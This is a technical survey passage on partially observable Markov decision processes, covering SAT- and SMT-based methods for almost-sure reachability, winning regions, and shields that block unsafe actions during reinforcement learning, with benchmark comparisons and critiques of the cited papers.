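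For this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target to any precision. In general POMDPs, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most one third. The algorithm builds a tree of possible beliefs and narrows a lower and an upper bound on the probability. The bounds converge because an agent that stays long enough among the same belief supports either becomes arbitrarily confident about everything it could ever learn there or has only finitely many possible beliefs. An approximation can't distinguish a best probability of 1 from one slightly below it, so this result does not show that limit-sure reachability is decidable.

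Posterior-deterministic and revealing POMDPs overlap, but neither class contains the other:

| Example | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing | Posterior-deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem, ordinary | No | No | Yes |
| Tiger problem with sure reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bearing that is already sound or cracked at the start | No | No | Yes |
| Repairable gluing machine with power cuts | Yes | No | No |
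| Probe that cannot reply | No | No | No |

In the last two examples, hidden random events create new uncertainty. The power cuts repeatedly remove it, but the ground station never learns whether the probe is awake.

### How often real systems qualify

Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice and leave the question to future work. Their main example is a system that occasionally resets in a way the agent can observe. Resets to a known state give weak revelation, but strong revelation requires every transition to have some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

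The 2026 paper by Asadi and colleagues describes a more specific case, in which each variable of the system has its own sensor that reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently and each has a positive chance of working, all of them sometimes work at once, so the POMDP is strongly revealing. With ten sensors that each work half the time, the agent gets a complete report about once in 1,024 steps. With 40 such sensors, it gets one about once in a trillion steps, or once in 35,000 years at one step per second. The agent may identify the state sooner by combining partial reports, but the strongly revealing condition does not guarantee this.

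A revelation has to identify the whole state, so a model with a permanently hidden variable, such as another driver's intention or a patient's response to a drug, usually satisfies neither condition, even if the agent sees everything else. Multi-environment MDPs suit such cases better, provided the hidden variable never changes.

Objectives that depend on the past can cause the same difficulty. For a temporal-logic task, the POMDP has to be revealing when combined with the automaton that tracks the agent's progress. Suppose a robot must return to room D forever if it has ever passed through room A, and to room E forever otherwise. The robot can learn its current room from a signal and still not know whether it passed through A earlier without noticing. The combined model can therefore fail both conditions even if the original model is strongly revealing.

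Sensors that can be wrong are a bigger obstacle than sensors that can fail to reveal the state. If the tiger problem's sure reports were wrong once in a billion times, they would no longer be revelations, and no strategy would escape with probability one, though in practice the agent would hardly notice the difference. Tests can't establish that an error rate is exactly zero. Three million correct reports in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in a million. A designer who relies on strong revelation therefore has to assume that some kinds of error never happen, and success with probability one is guaranteed only if that assumption is true.

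## Solving POMDP benchmarks with SAT solvers and symbolic methods

If 30 states share one observation, they form $2^{30}-1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$ possible belief supports. The exact algorithm for almost-sure reachability keeps a list of supports, so it can run out of time or memory even on a POMDP small enough to draw on one page. Some programs avoid the list by using a SAT solver, which looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. No known method solves every such formula quickly, but modern solvers can often solve very large ones.

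### A formula for a simple strategy

*A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) considers only strategies with a fixed, small memory. The simplest case is a memoryless strategy. Almost-sure reachability depends on which actions the strategy plays with positive probability, not on the exact probabilities, so Boolean variables are enough to describe the strategy.

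As a toy example, take a robot that has to reach its charger. It starts in one of two aisles that look the same, and it doesn't know which. It can recognise the hall, the charger and the stairs. It has two actions:

- "Back" takes the robot from either aisle to the hall. In the hall it has no effect.
- "Forward" takes the robot from the hall to the right aisle. In the right aisle it takes the robot to the charger with probability one half and otherwise leaves it where it is. In the left aisle it sends the robot down the stairs for good.

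Write $L$, $R$, $H$, $G$ and $X$ for the left aisle, right aisle, hall, charger and stairs, and $f$ and $b$ for the two actions. The formula has three kinds of variables:

- $A_{z,a}$ is true if the strategy might play action $a$ after observation $z$.
- $C_s$ is true if the strategy might bring the system to state $s$.
- $P_{s,j}$ is true if the strategy allows a path of at most $j$ steps from $s$ to the target.

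(Chatterjee and colleagues use an action variable for every state and add clauses that make states with the same observation agree. The shorter version with one variable per observation comes from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*.)

The first clauses require at least one action for each observation:

$$A_{\text{aisle},f} \lor A_{\text{aisle},b}, \qquad A_{\text{hall},f} \lor A_{\text{hall},b}.$$

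The robot may start in either aisle, so $C_L$ and $C_R$ are true. From there, the formula follows every allowed action to all its possible outcomes:

$$\begin{aligned}
C_L \land A_{\text{aisle},f} &\to C_X, & C_L \land A_{\text{aisle},b} &\to C_H,\\
C_R \land A_{\text{aisle},f} &\to C_R \land C_G, & C_R \land A_{\text{aisle},b} &\to C_H,\\
C_H \land A_{\text{hall},f} &\to C_R, & C_H \land A_{\text{hall},b} &\to C_H.
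\end{aligned}$$

The last group deals with paths. $P_{G,j}$ is true for every $j$, and $P_{s,0}$ is false for every other state. No path leads away from the stairs, so $P_{X,j}$ is always false. For $j$ from 1 to a chosen limit $k$,

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{L,j} &\leftrightarrow (A_{\text{aisle},f} \land P_{X,j-1}) \lor (A_{\text{aisle},b} \land P_{H,j-1}),\\
P_{R,j} &\leftrightarrow \big(A_{\text{aisle},f} \land (P_{G,j-1} \lor P_{R,j-1})\big) \lor (A_{\text{aisle},b} \land P_{H,j-1}),\\
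P_{H,j} &\leftrightarrow (A_{\text{hall},f} \land P_{R,j-1}) \lor (A_{\text{hall},b} \land P_{H,j-1}).
\end{aligned}$$

Finally, the constraint $C_s \to P_{s,k}$ for every state $s$ requires the robot to have a path to the charger from every state the strategy might take it to. This also rules out the stairs, because $P_{X,k}$ is false and so $C_X$ must be false.

The formula has no solution. Since $C_L$ is true and $C_X$ is false, the robot may never play "forward" in an aisle. But the robot can only reach the charger by playing "forward" in an aisle, so every path variable for $L$, $R$ and $H$ is false, which contradicts $C_L \to P_{L,k}$. If the robot starts in the hall instead, the formula has a solution with $k=2$ in which the robot always plays "forward". It does not need to avoid that action because it never enters the left aisle.

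A shortest path never visits a state twice, so a limit $k$ equal to the number of states is always large enough. Chatterjee and colleagues start with a small $k$ and raise it if the solver finds nothing, since failure with a small $k$ does not rule out a winning strategy. A solution found with any $k$ gives a winning strategy.

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the number of variables is proportional to $|S|(|A|+k)$, and the number of clauses is at most proportional to $|S|^2|A|k$. A more obvious formula, with variables for the exact state at each step of each path, can require a number of clauses proportional to $|S|^4$.

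### Adding a fixed amount of memory

The robot in the toy example can win with two memory values, "retreat" and "advance". It starts in "retreat" and plays "back". When it sees the hall, it switches to "advance" and plays "forward" from then on.

To find such strategies, Chatterjee and colleagues replace each state with a pair of a state and a memory value. The variable $A_{m,a}$ now means that the agent might play $a$ at memory value $m$, and $M_{m,z,a,m'}$ means that it might change its memory from $m$ to $m'$ after playing $a$ and observing $z$. One of the clauses for the robot is

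$$C_{L,\text{retreat}} \land A_{\text{retreat},b} \land M_{\text{retreat},\text{hall},b,\text{advance}} \to C_{H,\text{advance}}.$$

The strategy can reach only five pairs: either aisle with "retreat", and the hall, the right aisle and the charger with "advance". The longest of the shortest paths to the charger has three steps, so the solver finds the strategy with $k=3$.

Deciding whether a winning strategy with a given constant number of memory values exists is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the strategy, which can be checked with a graph search on the pairs. The problem is NP-hard even for memoryless strategies, and it stays in NP if the number of memory values grows polynomially with the size of the POMDP. This is consistent with the EXPTIME-completeness of almost-sure reachability,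 because some POMDPs need exponentially many memory values.

Limit-sure reachability, which is undecidable in general, also becomes decidable when the amount of memory is fixed. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* that this version is NP-complete. The SAT formula above would miss some of the strategies involved, because it records only which actions are possible and cannot express that one of them has to be rare. Suppose the gluing machine has to make just one joint, and a memoryless agent releases the clamp with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. It succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 0.980 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and tends to 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. To capture such strategies, Asadi and colleagues give each action a rank and let the agent play an action of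 rank $i$ with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^i$.

For a fixed threshold such as 0.9, the problem with constant memory is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Nobody knows whether that problem is in NP.

### A comparison with listing supports

Chatterjee and colleagues compared their formula, solved with the SAT solver Minisat, with their 2014 solver for robot tasks, which constructs supports explicitly. In the Hallway models, a robot that moves unreliably and senses only adjacent walls must find a goal among barriers and traps. In Escape, a robot must avoid a randomly moving agent that it can see only on neighbouring cells. In RockSample, a rover must take two samples from good rocks without touching a bad one. Each run was limited to 30 minutes.

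| Model | States | Explicit supports, seconds | SAT, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 11 × 8 | 3,573 | 128.9 | 0.6 |
| Hallway, 11 × 9 | 4,189 | Timeout | 0.9 |
| Hallway, 29 × 20 | 39,273 | Timeout | 1,157.1 |
| Hallway, 31 × 22 | 47,581 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Escape, 9 × 9 | 6,564 | 688.6 | 60.2 |
| Escape, 12 × 12 | 20,739 | Timeout | 505.1 |
| RockSample, nine rocks | 25,173 | 197.3 | 79.1 |

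The SAT method solved Hallway models with about ten times as many states as the explicit program could handle. Its advantage on RockSample was much smaller. The solver used at most 5.6 GB of memory, while the explicit program had taken around 30 GB when it timed out.

The comparison somewhat favors the SAT method. Its times exclude constructing the formula, which takes polynomial time but used a simple Python script. Chatterjee and colleagues also chose the number of memory values (two for Hallway and RockSample, five for Escape) and the path limit to suit each model. The explicit solver needs neither choice, and when it finds no strategy, none exists with any amount of memory.

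Their negative results also need care. They report that the Hallway models have no memoryless winning strategy, because the formula with one memory value has no solution. In that formula the action depends only on the memory value, so with one value the robot must choose from the same set of actions whatever it observes. The test therefore does not rule out a memoryless strategy in the usual sense, which could play different actions next to different walls. They also base the path limits for these results on the diameter of the model's graph. A strategy that avoids some actions may need paths longer than the diameter, so these limits do not justify the negative results without a further argument.

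### Growing a winning region

Solving the formula gives one strategy from one starting support. A shield needs as many winning supports as possible, because any that are missing from the region restrict the agent's choices. Sebastian Junges, Nils Jansen and Sanjit Seshia developed a method for finding them in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, presented at a verification conference in 2021. The agent must reach a target almost surely without ever entering a bad state.

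The method builds the region in rounds:

1. Ask the solver for a simple strategy that wins from some support outside the current region.
2. Keep the actions of this strategy fixed and ask for further states from which they also win.
3. For each observation, collect the winning states into one set and add this set to the region.
4. Start the next round, in which a new strategy may stop as soon as it enters the region and hand over to a stored strategy.

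The third step works because a memoryless strategy that wins from two states with the same observation also wins when the agent doesn't know which of them it is in. Every nonempty subset of a winning support also wins, so one solution of the formula can add a huge number of supports. As in the antichain methods, the program stores only the largest sets, each as a bit string with one bit per state.

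In the toy example, the first round can find the strategy that always plays "forward", which wins from the hall and from the right aisle. The region then contains $\{H\}$, $\{R\}$ and the charger. In the second round, the only new supports are those that contain the left aisle. The solver finds a strategy that plays "back" in both aisles and switches to the first strategy in the hall, which adds $\{L,R\}$ and completes the region. Both strategies are memoryless, and together they amount to the strategy with two memory values.

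A handover is allowed only if the stored strategy wins from every state the agent might be in. The formula has a variable $D_s$ that is true if the new strategy might hand over in state $s$, and a whole number $I_z$ that identifies the stored set it relies on at observation $z$. After the first round, the only stored set for the aisles is $\{R\}$, so the formula contains the clause

$$D_L \to I_{\text{aisle}} \neq 1.$$

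Without it, the robot could hand over in the left aisle and roll down the stairs. A strategy can also take one action and then hand over, even if the observation stays the same. Because of this small exception to memorylessness, the program often doesn't need to add memory.

Junges and colleagues also removed the path limit by replacing the variables $P_{s,j}$ with a single number for each state, its rank $r_s$. From every non-target state that the strategy might reach, some allowed action must either lead to a state of lower rank or allow a handover. A path along which the rank keeps falling cannot revisit a state, so it must end in the target or in the known region. Comparing ranks requires an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic, but the formula no longer grows with path length.

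Between rounds, the program makes some decisions without the solver. It treats the POMDP as fully observable to find states from which even an agent that sees everything risks entering a bad state. It also looks for observations at which a single action leads into the region from every possible state. Both checks take polynomial time.

### What an unfinished search guarantees

After every round, the agent can reach the target with probability one from each support in the region while keeping its supports inside the region. Stopping the program early therefore gives a region that may be too small but contains no losing support. The exact algorithm deletes losing supports as it runs, so stopping it early may leave some of them on its list.

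The program always stops, because there are only finitely many supports to add, but it may miss some. Suppose a valve has two positions that look the same. From the first position, turning it left opens it half the time and otherwise moves it to the second. From the second position, turning it right opens it half the time and otherwise moves it back to the first. Turning it the wrong way breaks it. An agent that knows the position can open the valve almost surely by alternating between left and right.

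The method finds no such strategy. A memoryless agent that might turn left in the first position might also turn left in the second and break the valve. Handing over after one turn would help only if the other position were already in the region, but it is excluded for the same reason. With two memory values, the original SAT formula yields the alternating strategy at once. Adding enough memory makes the incremental method complete too, but brings back the exponential growth the method was meant to avoid.

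### Results on grid worlds

Junges and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of task, each on two small grids:

- Rocks: collect a valuable rock and bring it to a drop-off zone without collecting a dangerous one.
- Refuel: cross the grid on limited energy, with noisy information about position and battery level.
- Evade: reach a destination without being caught by a faster agent.
- Avoid: keep away from patrols that move at uncertain speeds.
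- Intercept: meet an agent before it leaves through one of two exits.
- Obstacle: find the exit from an uncertain starting position, while sensing only traps and the exit itself.

They built the program on the model checker Storm and the SMT solver z3, and ran it on one core of a laptop with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. "First strategy" in the table is the time until the program found a strategy from the starting support, and "full run" is the time until it could no longer enlarge the region. "Single formula" is their own version of the 2015 method, with the best settings they found by hand. All times are in seconds.

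| Task and grid | States | Supports | First strategy | Full run | Single formula | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 331 | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | 17 | 19 | 120 | 400 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 226 | 753 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 219 |
| Refuel, 7 × 7 | 302 | $7.4\times10^{19}$ | 2 | 3 | <1 | Out of memory |
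| Evade, 6 × 6 | 4,232 | $1.1\times10^{8}$ | 49 | 142 | 12 | Timeout |
| Evade, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | $4.4\times10^{11}$ | 576 | 613 | 270 | Timeout |
| Avoid, 6 × 6 | 5,976 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 10 | 167 | 22 | Timeout |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 40 | 745 | 53 | Timeout |
| Intercept, 7 × 7, narrow view | 4,705 | $6.4\times10^{10}$ | 11 | 116 | 8 | Timeout |
| Intercept, 7 × 7, wide view | 4,705 | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | 2 | 86 | 1 | Timeout |
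| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | $1.1\times10^{9}$ | <1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | <1 | 30 | 195 | Out of memory |

The smaller Obstacle grid has 37 states but about $2^{30}$ supports, as one would expect if 30 of its states share an observation. These counts seem to include every set of states with the same observation, even those that can never be the agent's support, so they overstate the work for a program that explores only the supports reachable from the start.

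When only a strategy from the starting support is needed, the incremental method is not clearly faster than a single formula with ideal settings. It was faster on six of the twelve models, slower on five and equally fast on one. Its advantage is that it doesn't require finding those settings. With two memory values and a path limit of 30 for every model, the single formula solved four, timed out on six, and had no solution on the two Obstacle grids, where the robot needs more memory. On the larger Refuel grid, raising the path limit from 15 to 30 increased the time from under a second to 37 seconds.

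The full run is often worthwhile if the winning region will be used as a shield. On the larger Avoid grid, the program first found a strategy from the initial belief after 40 seconds, when it had about $6.9\times10^{10}$ winning supports. After 745 seconds it had about $2.9\times10^{17}$, about four million times as many.

Junges and colleagues chose the benchmarks, which are all small grids, and implemented both sides of the comparison. Still, the gap between their methods and those that explore supports directly is too large for these details to explain. They also published supplementary material with instructions for others, *Experiments for 'Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs'* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2021).

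### Storing supports in decision diagrams

The last column of the table comes from another symbolic method, which uses binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram represents a set of bit strings as a graph that checks one bit at a time and merges identical parts. If each bit records whether a certain state is in the support, a few checks can describe many supports. With 30 states, a single check that state 7 is absent covers 536,870,912 sets. Planning researchers had used such diagrams since 2006 for a problem that Chatterjee and colleagues identify as equivalent to almost-sure reachability.

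Junges and colleagues describe the belief-support MDP to Storm through rules for individual bits instead of listing its states. Each move takes two steps, first choosing an action and a possible observation, and then updating all the bits at once. This description stays small, but the diagrams Storm builds from it may grow large. Only three of the twelve models finished within the limits. The diagrams save space by merging identical parts, which works well when the bits follow simple patterns, but the possible positions of a robot whose location is uncertain depend on each other in complicated ways.

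The test that the paper runs with these diagrams is also flawed. It counts a POMDP as winning if the belief-support MDP almost surely reaches a support that lies entirely inside the target. This wrongly rejects the two-state chain and wrongly accepts the rig that is meant to break bearings. The SAT formula handles both cases correctly because it requires a path from each state separately. Junges and colleagues report that the two methods found the same regions on their benchmarks, but this comparison can only cover the three models on which the diagram method finished.

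### What makes a model easy or hard

Almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, so no encoding removes the exponential worst case. The reachability problem with ten loops of prime length needs about 6.5 billion memory values. A single formula for it would need a memory variable for each pair of values, which is more than $4\times10^{19}$ variables for every action and observation. The incremental method would avoid this formula but would have to work backwards from the goal through billions of supports, one handover at a time.

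The grid worlds are easier mainly because simple strategies are enough. Of the eleven models the single formula solved with its best settings, five needed no memory beyond the latest observation and four needed two memory values. Only the two Obstacle grids needed more, with six values for the smaller and five for the larger. Short paths also help by keeping the formula small.

The shape of the winning region also affects how hard it is to store. On the larger Rocks grid, practically all of the $7.7\times10^{25}$ (about $2^{86}$) supports are winning, so a single stored set of 86 states could account for nearly all of them as its subsets. A region of many small sets that barely overlap would be far harder to store, even if it contained fewer supports.

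Informative observations also help. The larger Evade grid has 8,108 states and 4,172 observations, so on average about two states share each observation. The number of states is as poor a guide to difficulty here as in the 2014 robot tests. The larger Rocks grid has a sixteenth as many states as the larger Avoid grid, but a full run took about as long and made 13 times as many solver calls.

These times come from one core of a laptop around 2020, so they are better evidence for how the methods rank than for what is possible today. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that any improvement in SAT solvers speeds up SAT-based methods without further work. A faster solver makes larger problems feasible, but in the worst case a few more states that share an observation can cancel the speedup.

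Another option is to split the model. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, use the incremental method and find that computing a winning region for the whole model limits the size of problem they can handle. Their example is a robot that crosses a 6 × 6 grid of four rooms to reach a flag and sometimes moves one cell too far. They first compute the winning region for the room with the flag. The winning cells where the robot can enter this room then become targets for the neighbouring rooms, and the program repeats this step until no region changes.

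The model of the first room includes the room's nine cells and four just outside it that the robot could reach in one move. Even if all 13 looked the same, there would be at most 8,191 supports, compared with more than 68 billion for 36 indistinguishable cells. This reduction depends on finding parts of the problem with few connections between them, which Sheng and colleagues do using knowledge of the task.

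## A shield for reinforcement learning in a partially observed environment

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trying actions, so without help it can discover a trap only by falling into it. A winning region computed in advance can prevent this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields built from such regions with five standard learning algorithms. Its tasks have reach-avoid objectives, meaning that the agent must reach a target with probability one and never enter a bad state.

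### The runtime loop

The shield stores the winning region $W$ and the agent's current belief support $B$. Each step of the loop works as follows:

1. For every action, the shield computes the supports that could follow, one for each possible observation.
2. It allows the actions for which all these supports are in the winning region:

$$\mathrm{Allow}(B) = \{\, a : \mathrm{succ}(B,a,o) \in W \text{ for every possible } o \,\}.$$

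3. The learner picks one of the allowed actions, by whatever method it likes.
4. The system moves, the agent gets an observation, and the shield updates $B$.

The learner does not need access to the winning region, because the software sets the probability of every blocked action to zero before the learner chooses.

For an example, take a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns:

| | A | B | C | D |
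|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trap | Start | | |
| 2 | Trap | | Trap | Trap |
| 3 | Goal | | | |

The robot can move north, south, east or west. It usually moves one cell but sometimes slips and moves two, and the outer walls stop it. It can sense only whether it is in a trap or at the goal. If it goes south twice and then west, the shield does the following:

| Step | Belief support | Allowed | Blocked |
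|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {B1} | North, south | West, east |
| 2 | {B2, B3} | North, south | West, east |
| 3 | {B3} | All four | None |

In the first step, west leads into a trap. East leads to {C1, D1}, which contains no trap, but the robot could never safely leave the top row, because going south from C1 or D1 might end in a trap and going west from C1 might carry it past B1 into A1. In the second step, the robot doesn't know whether it slipped. West would take it to the goal from B3 but into a trap from B2, so the shield blocks that move. After a second move south, the robot must be against the wall in B3, and west is safe.

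### What the shield has to know about the system

The slips in this example have no stated probability because the shield doesn't use one. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield computed from one model is valid for every system with the same possible transitions.

A missing transition, however, can make the shield unsafe. Suppose the designer overlooks the slips. In the model, the robot can then safely go east to C1 and come back, so the shield allows both moves. If the real robot slips on one move in five, it reaches C1 with probability 0.8 and then slips into the trap at A1 with probability 0.2, so the two allowed moves carry a 16% chance of ending in the trap. The support can also be wrong for a long time before an observation contradicts the model and reveals the error. The support is then empty, so the shield has no basis for allowing any move. Leaving out a possible starting state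 or observation can cause the same problems.

Extra transitions in the model do not compromise safety. They make the supports larger than necessary, so the shield may block safe actions, but the true state is always in the support. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem states the condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) Extra transitions can still invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal. If the model includes a door from D1 to the goal that is actually welded shut, the shield lets the robot go east. The robot then avoids the traps but never reaches the goal.

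Shields that tolerate some risk do need the probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that computes, for each action, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The tool blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold applies to each action separately, so an agent that takes a 1% risk a hundred times has about a 63% chance of failing. The tool works for fully observed models. No algorithm could compute such risks exactly for every POMDP over an unlimited time, because quantitative safety is undecidable.

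### Why a shield can't force progress

When the objective is safety alone, the largest winning region gives a most permissive shield. It blocks only actions that no safe strategy would take, and it always leaves the learner at least one action. A simpler filter that only checked the next support for traps could let the agent reach a support where every action might lead to a trap.

On the grid, a safety shield would allow the robot to go east at the start, because the robot could then stay in the top row forever by pushing against the north wall. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* therefore distinguishes two kinds of region. In a deadlock-free region, every support has an action that keeps the agent inside. In a productive region, every support also has a path to the target that never risks leaving the region. The supports {C1, D1}, {D1} and {B1, C1} together are deadlock-free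 but not productive. A reach-avoid shield needs a productive region, and it can use one found before the SAT search finishes.

Even a productive region doesn't force the robot to move toward the goal. From B1, the robot can push against the north wall forever, because no single wasted move makes the goal unreachable.

The usual remedy is to assume that the learner is fair. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* calls a strategy fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often at every support that recurs infinitely often, and claims that every fair strategy that obeys the shield reaches the target almost surely. This fairness condition isn't quite enough when the state is hidden. Suppose a door is locked every other second, the agent can't tell which seconds those are, and a push in an unlocked second opens the door half the time. Until the door opens, the support is always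 {locked, unlocked}. An agent that alternates each second between pushing and waiting takes both actions infinitely often, so it is fair by this definition. But if its first push falls in a locked second, all its later pushes do too, and the door never opens.

It is enough to require the stronger condition that the learner plays each allowed action with at least some fixed positive probability at every step. The earlier proof that random play reaches the target then applies with this probability in place of $1/|A|$. A learner that always explores a little meets the condition, but a trained agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value does not, and it could push against the wall forever.

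### Learning with and without the shield

Carr and colleagues used one model of each of the six tasks (Rocks, Refuel, Evade, Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle) on which Junges and colleagues had tested their SAT method. The five learning algorithms were REINFORCE, PPO, DQN, its variant DDQN, and a version of soft actor-critic with a recurrent network that can retain information from earlier observations. Most episodes ended within 100 steps. The rewards were sparse, meaning the agent got almost no positive feedback before it completed its task.

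For REINFORCE, they counted the episodes in which the agent entered a bad state. The counts are averages over the six tasks for 5,000 episodes:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent failed in 63% of its training episodes. If the second column also refers to 5,000 episodes, it still failed in about one in five episodes after training. The zeros follow from the theorem, because the shield and the simulated environment came from the same model. They confirm that the software works, but they don't show how well a model would match a real robot.

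The shield also helped the agents learn. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random hits a trap after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it can't hit one, and it finds the exit after about 47 steps, so it soon has successful episodes to learn from. In Avoid, the unshielded learner settled on hiding in a corner that the patrols can't reach, for a return of −100, while the best strategy has a return of 991. In Carr and colleagues' learning curves, shielded agents usually improve faster and reach higher returns, but DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best strategy.

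An agent that knows its belief support can still make unsafe moves without a shield. In one Obstacle run, a DQN agent with access to the support valued a move south at 784 and a move west at 733. Moving south was better from most of the positions the agent might have been in, but it led into a trap from the agent's actual position. On the same task, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would allow. This agent did much worse than a shielded agent that saw only the observation.

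The benefit varied between tasks. In Evade, an agent moving at random reaches the exit about 1% of the time without the shield and about 8% with it. The shield rarely intervenes, and when it does, it often blocks a collision that was very unlikely anyway, so returns barely changed. In Refuel, the unshielded agent did better than the shielded one when episodes were very short. It often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shield made the rover turn back to recharge. This advantage disappeared with longer episodes.

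Carr and colleagues also tried training with the shield and then removing it. In the runs they plot, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. When they removed it suddenly, the agent, which had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions, began to make mistakes. When they removed it gradually, they applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally took a forbidden action and received the penalty. This worked much better, but five violations remain, so the abstract's claim that agents "remain safe" after the shield is gone is too strong. Removing the shield, even gradually, makes sense only if reaching a bad state is tolerable.

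### Shields for larger models

Sheng and colleagues applied shields to online planning, in which an agent simulates possible futures before each move. Their planner, POMCP, approximates the belief with a collection of sampled states called particles. They tested two ways of adding a shield. "Prior pruning" removes blocked actions only for the next move, while "on-the-fly backtracking" also removes them inside the simulated futures. For large models, they used a factored shield, built from winning regions computed part by part. The next table gives average returns over ten runs, using on-the-fly backtracking for both shields:

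| Model | States | No shield | Unsafe visits without a shield | Single shield | Factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 741.9 | 40.0 | 904.5 | 760.8 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199.0 | 192.1 | Timeout | 933.6 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 1,001.1 | 0.7 | 1,020.9 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 1,013.3 | 0.5 | Timeout | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1,200,000 | 1,008.0 | 1.9 | Timeout | 540.4 |

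The shielded planners made no unsafe visits. A timeout means the program couldn't finish computing the winning region within an hour. On the largest model, the factored shield reduced the return by almost half, and with prior pruning the return fell to −119.0. Planning a move took 1.40 seconds instead of 0.87.

A factored shield can be too strict, because a plan that leaves a room and comes back may be safe even though no plan within the room is. A more serious weakness, which Sheng and colleagues warn about for prior pruning, is that the particles may miss an unsafe state. The same problem seems to affect on-the-fly backtracking, which also checks only sampled states. A random sample of 10,000 particles misses a state with a belief of one in a million 99% of the time. Tracking the exact support from the transition graph, as in the runtime loop above, would avoid this.

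Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, also divide the model into parts. If the agent might be in either of two parts, it may take only actions that the shields of both allow. The times below are for computing the shields, with a limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

| Model | States | Whole model, seconds | In parts, seconds |
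|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 10 | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | Timeout | 1,605 |
| Refuel, size 16 | 4,609 | Timeout | 860 |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade, size 10 | 16,391 | Timeout | 1,609 |
| Intercept, size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | Timeout | 4,601 |

The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in model size, but these results don't show it. Where the table lists both sizes, the largest model solved in parts has at most about five times as many states as the largest one solved whole. The paper also reports that shielded agents succeeded in 95% of runs after training, compared with 40% without a shield. However, the violation counts for unshielded agents (3,153 and 1,023) may not be new measurements, because they match the earlier study's exactly even though that study averaged over six tasks and this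 one has four.

The 2025 paper proves that no allowed action leads into a bad state, but not that an allowed action always exists. If the agent might be in either of two rooms, the shield for one room may allow only north and the shield for the other only south, so the combined shield allows no action. There is also no proof that the combined shield lets the agent reach its goal.

With several agents, the safety of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots that can't communicate stand on either side of a free cell, and only one of them may enter it. A shield can allow one robot to enter or wait, and the other only to wait. Yang and Yoshida (2026) compute such local shields automatically in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Each robot tracks the joint situations that fit its own observations and may take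 only actions allowed in all of them. Sometimes no action is left, which they call shield failure.

They tested robots that choose at random among their allowed actions. With two robots on a 4 × 4 grid, 72.7% of unshielded runs ended in a collision, and both robots reached their targets in the other 27.3%. Their more permissive shield prevented all collisions. When the robots could see two cells in each direction, 92.9% of runs succeeded. When they could see nothing around them, only 29.5% did, and the shield failed in 32.5%. With three robots that could see one cell in each direction, it failed in 41.4% of runs. A more cautious shield never failed, but at most 5.5% of its runs reached the targets, because it often kept the robots in place.

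### The limit for "eventually stay safe forever"

Safety and reach-avoid objectives have computable winning regions, so the difficulty is scale. The winning region is not computable in general for an almost-sure coBüchi objective, such as the robot mower's task of eventually staying off the flower bed for good. An exact shield for this task would allow an action if and only if the mower could still meet the objective almost surely, whatever it observed next.

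For any single POMDP, such a shield exists and is finite. Almost-sure winning depends only on the support, so a table with one row per support can list the allowed actions. But no algorithm can produce the correct table for every POMDP.

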